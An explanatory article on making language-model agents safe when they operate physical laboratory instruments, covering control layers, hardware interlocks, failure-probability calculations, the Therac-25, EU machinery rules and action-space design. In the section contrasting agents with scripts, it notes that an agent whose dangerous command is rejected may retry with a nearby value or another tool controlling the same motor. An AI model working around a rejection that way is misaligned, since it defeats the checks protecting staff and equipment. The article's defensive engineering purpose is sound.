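# Safety of AI agents that control physical instruments: action spaces, stateful tools and limits on motion

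## How a language model's command reaches a motor

Computers have controlled scientific instruments for decades. A scientist types a position or starts a script, and layers of software carry the command down to the electronics that turn a motor, open a shutter or read out a detector. In the last few years, laboratories have begun to put a language model at the top of that chain. The model takes a request in ordinary language, calls a software function, reads the result and chooses the next function to call. Its possible effects on the equipment depend on which functions it can call and on the checks in those functions and the layers below them.

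Much of the early practice comes from synchrotrons, electron accelerators that feed intense X-rays to experimental stations called beamlines. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes models operating an X-ray nanoprobe and an X-ray microprobe at the Advanced Photon Source, the synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. A model also runs a routine on the accelerator itself that sweeps magnets to measure the electron beam, although most of the accelerator deployment only reads data. The same paper describes a voice-controlled X-ray scattering experiment at another American synchrotron and a robotic platform for making materials. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 session at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley in which a scientist typed a two-sentence request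 and the model set up and launched a scan that moved two real motors. Biology laboratories are moving in the same direction. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) covers Ginkgo Bioworks, a company where robots have replaced lab benches.

### The layers

An agent is a language model that chooses tool calls, receives their results and continues until a task is done. A tool is a named function with defined arguments, such as "move this stage to that position". A model only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, runs the model, passes its tool calls to a tool server and returns the results. The tool server is another program, which offers the tools and carries out the calls. The control layer sits between the tools and the electronics, and staff and their scripts use it too.

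Suppose a scientist types "move the sample stage to 30 mm". The stage is a motorised platform that carries the sample along one axis. In this example, it starts at zero and travels at 2 mm per second. The request passes through six layers.

| Layer | Information it holds | What it can refuse | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The request, tool descriptions, earlier results | It may decline or ask a question, but nothing enforces this | Seconds |
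| Harness | List of tools, user's identity, approvals | Tools not on the list, calls that a person rejects | Milliseconds, or as long as the person takes |
| Tool server | Rules for the arguments, any instrument state it reads | Invalid arguments, calls at the wrong moment | Milliseconds to tenths of a second |
| Control layer | Running procedure, allowed range, reported position | Targets outside the range, commands during a scan | About 0.1 seconds |
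| Device controller | Target in motor steps, state of the end-of-travel switches | Motion past a switch | Milliseconds |
| Motor drive | Motor current, the signal that enables motion | Motion after a fault or without the enabling signal | A millisecond or less |

These times are approximate. The figure for the control layer is the shortest standard update period that *EPICS Training* (Oven, 2025) lists for EPICS, a common control system, though facilities can configure shorter ones. The other figures are typical orders of magnitude, and a busy network or a slow model can make the delays much longer. The stage covers 10 mm in the five seconds that a model might need to read a result and respond, 0.2 mm in 0.1 seconds, and 2 micrometres in a millisecond. Anything that has to stop a moving stage short of a nearby obstacle therefore belongs low in the chain.

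### From a sentence to a tool call

The model has no direct view of the stage. It works from the scientist's words, the descriptions of the tools and whatever earlier calls returned. Its answer to the request is a short piece of structured text, which the harness turns into a message. Without the request number and some metadata, the message might look like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "move_sample_stage",
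            "arguments": {"position_mm": 30}}}
```

The format comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which harnesses find and call tools. A harness asks a tool server for its list of tools, and each entry gives a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. Developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The standard lets developers replace one part without rewriting the others. Du and colleagues report that staff at Argonne have repeatedly changed models and harnesses without touching the code that controls the instruments. A check in the tool server keeps working after such a change, but an instruction written for one model may not.

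The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, each request now stands alone, and a server that needs to link calls gives the model an identifier to send back. But the stage stays where the last command left it, and a tool server cannot assume that whoever asks for 30 mm also made the previous move or knows where the stage is now.

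The harness is the natural place to ask a person for approval. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. It requires servers to validate every input. BAIT MCP, a tool server in use at the Advanced Photon Source, has no approval step because its developers wanted one consistent policy in the harness, where the operator can see it. If the harness has no approval step either, the model can move hardware without a person's review.

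On the tool server, ordinary code checks the request. A schema check confirms that the position is a number. A range check, if the developer wrote one, rejects an out-of-range value such as 300 mm. The code can also query the control layer to find out whether a detector is in the way. If the code rejects the request, it returns an error message to the model.

### From the tool server to the stage

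Many synchrotrons build their control layer from two packages, Bluesky and EPICS. Bluesky is a Python library for specifying and running experiments. The Bluesky Project's *Leverage the SciPy Ecosystem* lists companion software, including Ophyd, which represents each device as a Python object, and the Queue Server, which lets other programs queue and run measurement procedures, or "plans", remotely. EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, connects this software to the hardware. Its servers, called input/output controllers, handle the devices and publish their values over the network. The EPICS project counts eight hundred of these controllers at the Advanced Photon Source. A program with access can read, monitor or write to each value by name.

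BAIT MCP sends its requests to the Queue Server, which has a single slot for plans and for commands that change a device. If a scan occupies the slot, the Queue Server rejects a command to move the stage. Requests to read the position take a different route and go through even during a scan. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the Queue Server can block only commands that pass through it, so it cannot stop a second program from writing to EPICS directly or an operator from moving the motor by hand.

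If the slot is free, Ophyd writes the number 30 to the stage's "motor record", the EPICS software object that represents one motor. The record then converts the number into motor steps. The Advanced Photon Source's *Motor Record and related software* gives the two equations:

user position = dial position × direction + offset

step size = distance per revolution ÷ steps per revolution

If the direction is +1, the offset is 5 mm and the screw advances 1 mm per revolution of a 200-step motor, then the user's 30 mm is 25 mm on the dial scale, each step is 0.005 mm, and the target is step 5,000. A wrong offset or step size sends the stage to the wrong place, even though the position in user coordinates still reads 30 mm.

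The record also compares the target with its soft limits, the position bounds that software enforces. If the target is outside them, the record sets a violation flag and the motor doesn't move. The effect of a write depends on a switch in the record, and the tool call doesn't show how that switch is set. In the normal setting, writing 30 moves the stage to 30 mm. In the calibration setting, the same write relabels the stage's current position as 30 mm without moving it, so later moves to the same coordinate end at a different physical position.

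The device controller receives the target position, measured in motor steps, and generates the pulses. The motor's speed rises steadily, holds, and falls again. With half a second for each ramp, and ignoring the small speed at which a stepper motor starts, the move takes 30/2 + 0.5 = 15.5 seconds. The motor drive turns the pulses into current in the windings. Neither the controller nor the drive has any information about what the scientist wanted or what sits on the stage, but they are connected to the limit switches, physical sensors that stop an axis at a set point near the end of its travel. The Rutherford Appleton Laboratory's *Galil default parameters*, a guide to settings for one make of controller, specifies soft limits slightly before these switches for normal running. It specifies that the soft limits are off during commissioning, so they give no protection until somebody turns them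 on again.

### The way back up

A readback is a value measured from the instrument, not the value that software commanded. The motor record has a readback field, but the field does not always hold a measurement. By default, its value comes from the motor hardware, and for a simple stepper that value is a count of steps. The field follows the real motion only if staff have fitted an encoder (a sensor on the axis) and configured the record to use it. Otherwise, if a stepper stalls at 22 mm during a move to 30 mm, the readback can still reach 30 mm.

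If the stage has an encoder, the record compares the encoder's reading with the target position and repeats the move if the gap is too large, up to a set number of retries. It then sets a "done" flag whether or not the stage has reached the target, and a separate flag marks a miss. A tool that checks only the "done" flag will report success even when the stage has stopped short.

When the stage hits a limit switch, the record overwrites the commanded position with the position it reads. If the tool server requested 30 mm and the axis stopped at 27 mm, both fields now show 27, so comparing them won't reveal that the move fell short. The tool server has to keep its own copy of the requested position.

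The result passes up through Ophyd and the tool server to the harness, which adds it to the text that the model reads next. A 15-second move may exceed the harness's time limit. Du and colleagues describe a harness that then gives the model an interim message with a job number and the status "executing", and delivers the real result later. They add that the instrument may have accepted a command even if no answer arrives. Sending the move again is harmless if the target is an absolute position, but a repeated relative move of 5 mm shifts the motor 10 mm in total.

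### What is at stake

Mishaps can harm people, equipment, samples or data. The following are hypothetical examples of what these layers permit.

A technician reaches in to change a sample while an agent waits for a measurement to finish. When the measurement ends, the agent sends its next move command, and the stage closes on the technician's hand.

The motor record lets a program "jog" a motor, which starts it with one message and stops it with a second. The Advanced Photon Source warns that if a busy network loses the second message, the motor keeps running until it reaches its limit switch or hard stop. A detector closer than the switch would be hit first. With an agent, the stop message may also never be sent, because the harness may crash or the model may make other calls instead.

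Delay between commands can by itself damage a sample. If an agent has separate tools for the shutter and the detector, it may open the shutter and then take ten seconds to compose the next call. A protein crystal that should have received one second of X-rays will have received ten before the measurement begins.

Damage to data may go unnoticed the longest. If a stepper motor stalls at 22 mm while its counter reads 30 mm, the measurement looks normal, but the file records a position on the sample that the beam never reached.

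### Permission and interlock

Permissions determine who may request an action. In Lightfall, the control platform at the Advanced Light Source, a staff login gives the agent device-setting commands that an ordinary user's login does not, and the operator must approve any motor move beyond a configurable distance. An approved move can still be dangerous, for instance because the person who approved it had not seen the detector. An interlock stops a dangerous action regardless of who requested it or what the commanding software outputs. Pandolfi and colleagues therefore place the agent and its tools outside the system that protects people and equipment, and leave that protection to the device controllers and separate safety hardware, which block unsafe commands from humans and models alike.

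Du and colleagues use "interlock" more loosely, for the Queue Server's refusal to move a device during a scan. Another program can bypass the Queue Server, so that refusal is better thought of as a lock among cooperating programs. More broadly, they advise treating the agent as a "fallible operator" and putting limits on travel and speed in firmware or the control layer wherever possible, which fits the strict sense of "interlock" well.

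### How an agent differs from a script

Beamline staff have run unattended scripts for years, and a script can also drive a stage into a detector. But a script's author fixes the sequence of actions in advance, so a colleague can read it, and a rehearsal without a sample uses much the same commands as the real run. An agent chooses its sequence as it goes, so a reviewer has to consider what the tools allow in any order and in any state of the instrument.

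A simple script usually stops at an error, but the Model Context Protocol specification treats tool errors as feedback that a language model can use to adjust its arguments and try again. This is useful when the model wrote a date in the wrong format, but if the tool rejected a 30 mm command because something is in the way, the model may next try 29 mm or a different tool that controls the same motor.

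The model may also misread the instruction. In another session at the Advanced Light Source, a scientist asked the agent to build a control panel and named the axes in everyday terms. The agent flagged one doubtful match for checking, but it also assigned "LL Z" to the wrong device without flagging it. The scientist corrected the error afterwards. Establishing an error rate would take controlled tests, but this case shows a kind of mistake that a range check can miss, because a position of 30 mm may also be within the wrong motor's allowed range.

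A model can also misread a tool's results. If it takes "executing" to mean "finished", it will open the shutter while the stage is still moving. The calls to move the stage and open the shutter both have valid arguments, so a tool server that checks only the arguments will accept both.

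## Interlocks that hold whatever the software does

Some wrong calls will pass every check in the tool server, so the equipment also needs interlocks. Choosing them starts with listing the ways the instrument could injure someone or damage something.

### Assigning each hazard to a layer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, describes the usual procedure. The manufacturer works out how people will use and misuse the machine, identifies the hazards, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each injury. It then designs out the hazards it can, next adds guards and protective devices for the rest, and finally warns users about whatever risks remain.

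Mounting the detector where the stage cannot reach it comes first in that order, and a line in a model's prompt such as "never move past 28 mm" comes last because it is a warning. Where neither the firmware nor the control library enforces a limit, Du and colleagues want tool developers to write one into the tools.

Severity, reversibility and speed determine how close to the hardware the protection must be. The table applies these criteria to a hypothetical beamline with the same 2 mm per second stage as before.

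| Hazard | Can staff undo the harm? | Time available | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray shutter opens with someone inside the enclosure | No | None, because exposure starts at once | Door interlock and search procedure |
| Stage closes on a technician's hand | Often not | 5 seconds for a 10 mm gap | Door interlock that cuts motor power |
| Stage hits a detector 1 mm beyond its normal travel | No, and a replacement may take months | 0.5 seconds | Limit switch that acts on the motor drive |
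| Cooling water stops while the beam heats a mirror | No | Seconds | Flow switch that closes a shutter |
| Shutter stays open on a protein crystal | No, but there may be another crystal | About 1 second | Timer in the shutter controller |
| File records a position the beam never reached | Yes, by repeating the scan | Hours or days | Check in the tool server |

The time available has to cover braking as well as detection, so a protection that works at one speed may fail at a higher one. If the control layer detects the problem after 0.1 seconds and the stage takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, a stage moving at 2 mm per second travels 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 mm and stops just short of the detector. At 10 mm per second, with the same reaction and braking times, the stage needs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 mm to stop, so it hits the detector.

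Nothing in the chain detects hands, so having five seconds to react does not protect them. A switch on the enclosure door avoids this problem by cutting motor power whenever a person could reach in. No switch can recognise bad data, but software has time to compare readings, so the tool server is a reasonable place to check for it.

### Switches, relays and emergency stops

A protective limit switch normally carries current while the axis is within its range. At the end of travel, the switch opens and interrupts the current, which stops the motor. A cut cable or loose plug has the same effect. A switch wired to the signal that enables the motor drive stops the motor even when the controller is still sending pulses. If the switch is wired only to the device controller, the protection depends on the controller's firmware, and some controllers let software disable or invert the input.

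A safety relay takes signals from such switches and cuts power through two contacts in series, so the machine still stops if one contact welds shut. The relay also checks its contacts before each restart and will not reset if one has stuck. Larger installations use a safety controller, a programmable unit in which two or more processors run the same logic and compare their results. An ordinary controller with a standby unit gives much weaker protection. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis points out that the standby takes over only after the system detects a fault in the primary unit, so an undetected fault leaves the faulty unit in control. A second copy of the tool server would have the same weakness and the same bugs.

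An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine when they see that other safeguards have failed or are about to fail. The machinery regulation requires it to work in every operating mode and to hold the stop until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one, so a move an agent sent before the stop must not resume automatically. The regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

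IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping:

- Category 0 removes power from the motor immediately.
- Category 1 brakes the axis under power and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brakes the axis and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A horizontal stage can usually take category 0, but a vertical axis carrying a heavy detector may drop when it loses power unless it has a brake. A robot arm swinging a tray of samples stops more predictably in category 1. Category 2 suits a pause between measurements, when the stage has to hold its position.

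Doors and movable guards need an interlock that keeps the machine from starting until they are closed and stops it when they open. If someone could open the door and reach a moving part before it stopped, the regulation also requires a lock that holds until the danger has passed. A centrifuge that takes minutes to spin down needs this lock, but a stage that stops in half a second may not. If any component of the interlock is missing or broken, the machine must stop or fail to start.

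### Machine protection and personnel protection

Accelerators and light sources usually have two protection systems. The personnel protection system keeps people away from radiation, and the machine protection system keeps the beam from damaging the equipment.

At a typical beamline, the sample sits in a shielded room called a hutch. Before X-rays enter, a staff member walks through the hutch, presses search buttons in a fixed order to show that they have looked everywhere, then leaves and closes the door. The personnel protection system locks the door and allows the shutter to open. If someone forces the door open, the system closes the shutter, and if the shutter does not close, it shuts off the accelerator beam. Facilities generally build this system with duplicate switches and logic, test it on a schedule, and require a formal review before anyone changes it.

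Machine protection systems monitor quantities such as cooling-water flow, vacuum pressure, temperature and beam position. Depending on the fault, they close a valve, insert a shutter or dump the beam. They often have to act very fast. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, each beam stores 362 megajoules at the design energy and circles the ring about 11,000 times a second, so a person or a language model would have no time to intervene.

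Keeping the two systems separate lets staff adjust machine protection without affecting personnel safety. Machine protection thresholds may change with the beam current or the experiment, and operators sometimes mask an input for a low-power test. Nobody should be able to mask a door switch. It helps an agent to read the status of both systems, because otherwise it can't tell why a shutter won't open and may try other commands. It doesn't need to reset, mask or bypass either system.

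Neither system is likely to cover a sample stage that a visiting team bolted to the table last week. The stage poses no radiation hazard and cannot harm the accelerator, but it can crush a finger or a detector. The beamline has to provide its own interlocks for this kind of equipment, which is also the kind an agent is most likely to move.

### How often an interlock fails

Engineers rate an interlock by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511 applies the same levels to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. The ranges below come from its first edition, IEC (2003). The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand.

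| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the device that removes power. An expensive safety controller does little good if it is connected to an unreliable switch. According to the standard, engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure, such as design mistakes, only by judgement.

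Suppose an agent sends 20,000 commands a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. A software check stops nine out of ten dangerous commands, and an interlock behind it fails 0.5% of the times it is needed. These figures are illustrative, and the 1 in 10,000 rate in particular would take a great many trials to establish.

20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2 dangerous commands a year

2 × 1/10 = 0.2 commands a year that reach the interlock

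0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 accidents a year

That is an average of one accident every thousand years. The software check alone would allow one every five years, and the interlock alone would allow one every hundred years.

The 0.5% depends on maintenance. A switch that has stuck closed gives no sign of it until someone tests it or the stage runs past it. If dangerous faults arise at a constant rate and stay hidden until the next test, a fault lasts half the test interval on average:

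average probability of failure on demand ≈ fault rate × test interval ÷ 2

If an interlock develops a dangerous fault once in a hundred years and the laboratory tests it every year, its probability of failing when needed is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, which is SIL 2. If the laboratory tests it every five years, the probability rises to 0.025, which puts the same hardware in the SIL 1 range and makes the accident rate five times as high.

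IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction an engineer may credit to the software check. The 2003 edition requires the risk reduction factor of an ordinary control system to be below 10. The current edition, which Marszal reads aloud in a Kenexis podcast recorded in January 2025, allows a factor of 10 or less. Stopping nine in ten commands, as in the example, is a factor of exactly 10, the most the current edition allows and slightly more than the 2003 edition did. Marszal adds that a site earns this credit by documenting the function, testing it, protecting it against tampering and controlling changes to it. Synchrotrons aren't bound by the standard, but there is little reason to credit a tool server that developers revise every few weeks with a higher factor than a refinery's control system.

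The current edition also restricts how many protections in one scenario may run through the same control system. It allows two if the accident starts elsewhere and one if a failure of the control system starts it. Marszal's own analysis suggests that two protections can together reach a factor of 100, but not 1,000, if they share nothing except the central processor. It is safer to count a range check in the tool server and a soft limit in the motor record as one protection, because both use the same scale, which shifts when a stepper motor loses steps.

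An agent that works day and night might send 200,000 commands a year. At the same error rate, there would be two demands a year on the interlock, and accidents would rise to 0.01 a year. The laboratory would also need to redo the assessment, because IEC 61508 rates safety functions with more than one demand a year by their dangerous failures per hour. The command-rate limits that Du and colleagues recommend help to keep the accident rate down by limiting the number of commands.

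Retries are harder to account for. If the tool server rejects a dangerous command, the agent may try a variation. If it tries five versions and the check has an independent 10% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Demands on the interlock then rise to about 0.8 a year, and the accident rate quadruples to about 0.004 a year.

### A shared position sensor

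The calculation multiplies the failure rates of the software check and the interlock, which is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose the interlock is a safety controller that cuts motor power when the stage passes 28 mm, and it reads the position from the same encoder as the tool server. If the encoder is loose on its shaft and reads 20 mm when the stage is at 28 mm, both protections permit another 5 mm of travel.

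If the encoder is wrong on 1% of the occasions when a dangerous command arrives, and the earlier figures hold for the other 99%, the accident rate is:

2 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.005) ≈ 0.021 a year

That is one accident about every 48 years instead of one every thousand years. The encoder accounts for nearly all of this risk, so a better safety controller would barely reduce it.

The real figure could be worse, because the calculation treats the loose encoder and the dangerous command as unrelated. The agent also reads the encoder, and may command 5 mm of travel because the reading shows 8 mm of free space. The same fault would then produce the dangerous command and disable both protections against it. IEC does not allow normal control and a safety function to share a device whose failure would both upset normal control and create the need for the safety function, unless an analysis shows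 that the overall risk is acceptable.

A second encoder on the same loose shaft would not help, since both would slip together. Marszal gives a similar example from process plants, where two pressure or flow sensors with separate connections can still clog at the same time because they sit in the same fluid. A mechanical switch fixed to the frame responds to the stage's actual position, so a slipped encoder or a lost step does not affect it. With that switch in place, the laboratory can let the agent and the tool server use the encoder freely.

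### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for both control and protection. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. For X-rays, it used a far more intense electron beam and rotated a turntable to put a metal target in the beam's path. Without the target, that beam could kill the patient. According to *System Safety*, an article on the teaching site Computing Cases, software on the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 mainly made the machines more convenient to operate. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of the hardware interlocks with software.

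In two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator entered the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the magnets and missed the change, so the Therac-25 fired an X-ray-strength beam with no target in place. The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its independent hardware protection shut the machine down, so the fault was only a nuisance that blew fuses.

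The January 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on each pass, and a byte returns to zero after 255, so it skipped the check on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press the button during one of those passes.

*The Therac-25 Incidents*, from Wilfrid Laurier University, recounts that AECL's first safety analysis left out the software, and that investigators assumed hardware was to blame when problems began. It also describes how reliability was confused with safety. Software that has worked thousands of times is reliable, but it may still be unsafe when it receives a sequence of inputs that nobody has tried. An experienced operator produced such a sequence just by typing quickly, and an agent can produce many of them at any hour.

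The later corrections included a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse, even if the cause was an undiscovered software bug. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent mechanism that protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner attribute most computer-related accidents to faulty requirements, including situations that the designers forgot or handled badly. An agent that opens a shutter while the stage is moving would fit that description, since the tool's code might do what its developer intended. About 30 years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still fit.

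### When a software limit becomes a regulated safety function

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Software can perform such a function, and the regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" as an example of a safety component. Whether the regulation covers a particular limit at a laboratory depends on several facts about the machine.

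The regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A test rig that a group builds for one experiment probably qualifies. A robot arm from a catalogue does not, because its maker didn't design it specially for research. A purpose-built stage that stays on a beamline for ten years is hard to call temporary. If a laboratory builds a machine within the regulation's scope for its own use, it counts as the manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

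Whether a limit counts as a safety component also depends on its purpose, because the definition covers only components whose failure would endanger people. A soft limit that only keeps a stage away from a detector protects property, so it falls outside the definition. If the laboratory also relies on that limit to keep the stage away from a technician's fingers, the limit performs a safety function. That protection is a safety component if a supplier sells it separately. If it is built into the machine, it is part of the control system and must meet the requirements for control systems.

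Under those requirements, the manufacturer must set the limits of a safety function in its risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine may change them in a way that creates a hazard. An EPICS soft limit that any program on the network can rewrite does not meet that condition. Connecting a remote device, such as a computer running an agent, must not lead to a hazardous situation. If the machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, its control system must also keep it within its defined task and movement space and be able to record data on its safety decisions.

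Adding an agent to a machine that already complies can reopen the question of whether it complies. The regulation treats an unplanned physical or digital change as a substantial modification if it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The machine must also then need either new guards that require changes to the safety control system or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough. An agent that sends the same moves as a human operator from behind a locked door may change nothing, but one that can start a robot at night while a cleaner is in the room may well require a new guard.

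The strictest procedures apply to safety functions that rely on machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. A fixed limit of 28 mm does not use machine learning, regardless of what sends the commands. A neural network that detects people in camera images and stops the robot is much closer to that description. The regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving.

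Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is a format for files that describe a device and how an AI may safely operate it, for example by limiting the speed and angles of a robot arm. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that such a file may be a regulated safety component. That depends on what enforces the limits. If the model only reads the file, the file works like an instruction manual, and the model can make a mistake. If a supplier sells the file as part of a controller that enforces the limits to protect people, it could meet the definition of a safety component. TNW also notes that manufacturers can no longer certify products in high-risk categories themselves. A fixed speed limit is not in the machine-learning category, but a logic unit that enforces it falls into another listed category with its own procedures.

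The European Union amended these rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Until then, an AI safety component in a machine was due to fall under both the machinery regulation and the high-risk requirements of the AI Act. The amendment removes most of the AI Act's direct application and instructs the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the wait for these requirements a two-year limbo and object that voluntary standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

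Their concern is reasonable, but the amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so machinery faces no extra delay unless the Commission is late. The general requirements for control systems, guards and stops still apply from January 2027. A further amendment, in a June 2026 Council of the EU text, covers putting manufacturers' declarations of conformity online.

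ISO 10218 contains the detailed engineering rules for robot arms. In 2025 it had its first major revision since 2011. According to IBF Solutions, the older edition generally required safety functions to reach performance level d with a category 3 design. Level d means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, and category 3 means the system keeps working after any single fault. The new edition sets out the requirements in more detail and divides robots into two classes. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for the less hazardous Class I as 10 kg, 50 newtons and 250 mm per second.

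A slow stage can still exceed the force limit. A motor that delivers 0.2 newton-metres through a screw with a 1 mm pitch and 30% efficiency pushes with 2π × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.001, or about 380 newtons. The stage in the running example moves at less than a hundredth of the speed limit for Class I, but with that motor it would push with more than seven times the force limit.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers only industrial environments and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so a laboratory still has to assess the gripper, the samples and the enclosure. The EU listed this edition as a harmonised standard under the old directive on 7 September 2026, which lets manufacturers use it to show that they comply with the law. Anyone commissioning a robot after 20 January 2027 should check the standard's status under the new regulation.

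ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that has no part in the function and, by design, cannot affect it. An agent controlling an instrument protected by a hardware interlock belongs in the second category only if it cannot change the interlock's settings, reset it or bypass it.

### Rigidity and cost

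Research instruments change constantly. One group needs the detector 5 mm from the sample and the next needs it half a metre away, so a limit switch in the right place for the first experiment will block the second. A laboratory with a small budget may also have nobody qualified to design a safety circuit.

For equipment, a laboratory can weigh the cost of an interlock against the loss it prevents. In the worked example, the software check alone allows 0.2 accidents a year. If each destroys a €500,000 detector, the expected loss is €100,000 a year, and the interlock reduces it to €500. For a €2,000 camera, the expected loss without an interlock is €400 a year, and the software check may be enough. This reasoning does not apply to injuries, because the law requires protection and a laboratory cannot budget for the harm.

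An interlock's switch and relay often cost less than the staff time spent on testing and the beam time lost to false trips. Frequent false trips also tempt people to bypass the interlock, and a forgotten bypass removes the protection without any visible sign. IEC requires a safety system's specification to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips and how staff will clear any bypass.

Refineries avoid some trips by letting ordinary control act first. Marszal gives the example of furnaces that heat liquid in tubes. If the flow drops, the control system turns the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes and avoids a long restart. The safety system puts the flame out only if the problem continues. A beamline can do the same by having software pause the scan at 28 mm and a switch cut the power at 29 mm. Most mistakes then delay the scan by a few seconds, and the switch rarely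 has to act.

There are also practical ways to make interlocks less rigid. The machinery regulation permits operation with a guard open if a lockable selector disables the other control modes, the machine moves only while someone holds down a control, and the hazardous functions run only under reduced-risk conditions. A beamline could use a key in this way during alignment and give the agent no access to that mode. For a temporary set-up, a metal block clamped to the rail can stop a slow stage if the motor current is low enough for the motor to stall harmlessly. The block is outside software control, and staff can move it in a minute.

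Some laboratory hazards produce no simple physical signal that an interlock could detect. A limit switch cannot detect that a robot has picked up the wrong vial, or that the vial's contents will react with what is already in the flask. Preventing those accidents depends on which actions the agent can request and what its tools check before carrying them out.

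## Choosing which actions the agent can take

An interlock limits the damage a dangerous command can do. A laboratory can also reduce the number of dangerous commands by choosing what the agent can request.

### The action space as a set

A call is a tool together with its arguments. For each state s of the instrument, let A(s) be the set of calls the agent can make. The action space is the collection of these sets over all states. The permitted set P(s) contains the calls that the system should carry out in state s:

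P(s) ⊆ A(s)

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid subset in the same way for an agent that runs drug-discovery software. Its constraints concern each tool's arguments and each agent's role. On an instrument, the subset also depends on where the parts are. Most harnesses always offer the same tools, so A(s) hardly changes, while P(s) can change with every move.

Suppose the sample stage can move to any whole millimetre from 0 to 50, and a detector can slide into its path at 29 mm. One tool moves the stage, one opens or closes the shutter, one inserts or retracts the detector, and one takes an exposure. The agent can therefore make 51 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 56 different calls. The instrument has 160 collision-free states: 102 with the detector out, and 58 with the detector in and the stage at 28 mm or below.

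The 160 states and 56 calls give 8,960 combinations, of which 1,320 cause a collision. In 1,276 of these, the stage runs into the detector. In the other 44, the detector slides into the stage, which no check on the stage's target can prevent.

A reviewer can't read every sequence the agent might produce, because there are 56¹⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) sequences of ten calls. But a program can quickly check all 8,960 combinations of state and call. If every permitted call takes the instrument from one safe state to another, every sequence of permitted calls is safe, whatever its length. This argument fails if the description of the state omits something that matters. For instance, a detector inserted while the stage is moving could be hit, so the description has to include motion.

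### Coscientist

Coscientist, a chemistry agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, shows that the number of tools is a poor measure of the action space. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes four commands that "define the action space". GOOGLE searches the web, DOCUMENTATION looks up hardware manuals, PYTHON runs calculations, and EXPERIMENT runs the model's code on laboratory hardware, such as a pipetting robot. EXPERIMENT alone lets the agent choose any volume, position and order of operations that the robot's software accepts.

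PYTHON code ran in an isolated container to protect the user's computer. A container like this wouldn't protect a robot from EXPERIMENT code, because that command is meant to control the robot.

Coscientist's ability to write its own code proved useful when it had to run two reactions on a heater-shaker released after GPT-4's training data ended. It first used a wrong method name, then consulted the documentation, corrected its program and ran it. Chemical analysis found the target products of both reactions. A wrong method name is easy to catch because the software returns an error, but the software would have run a valid method with the wrong volume. In another test, the model's code ran successfully at a remote laboratory, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine sample.

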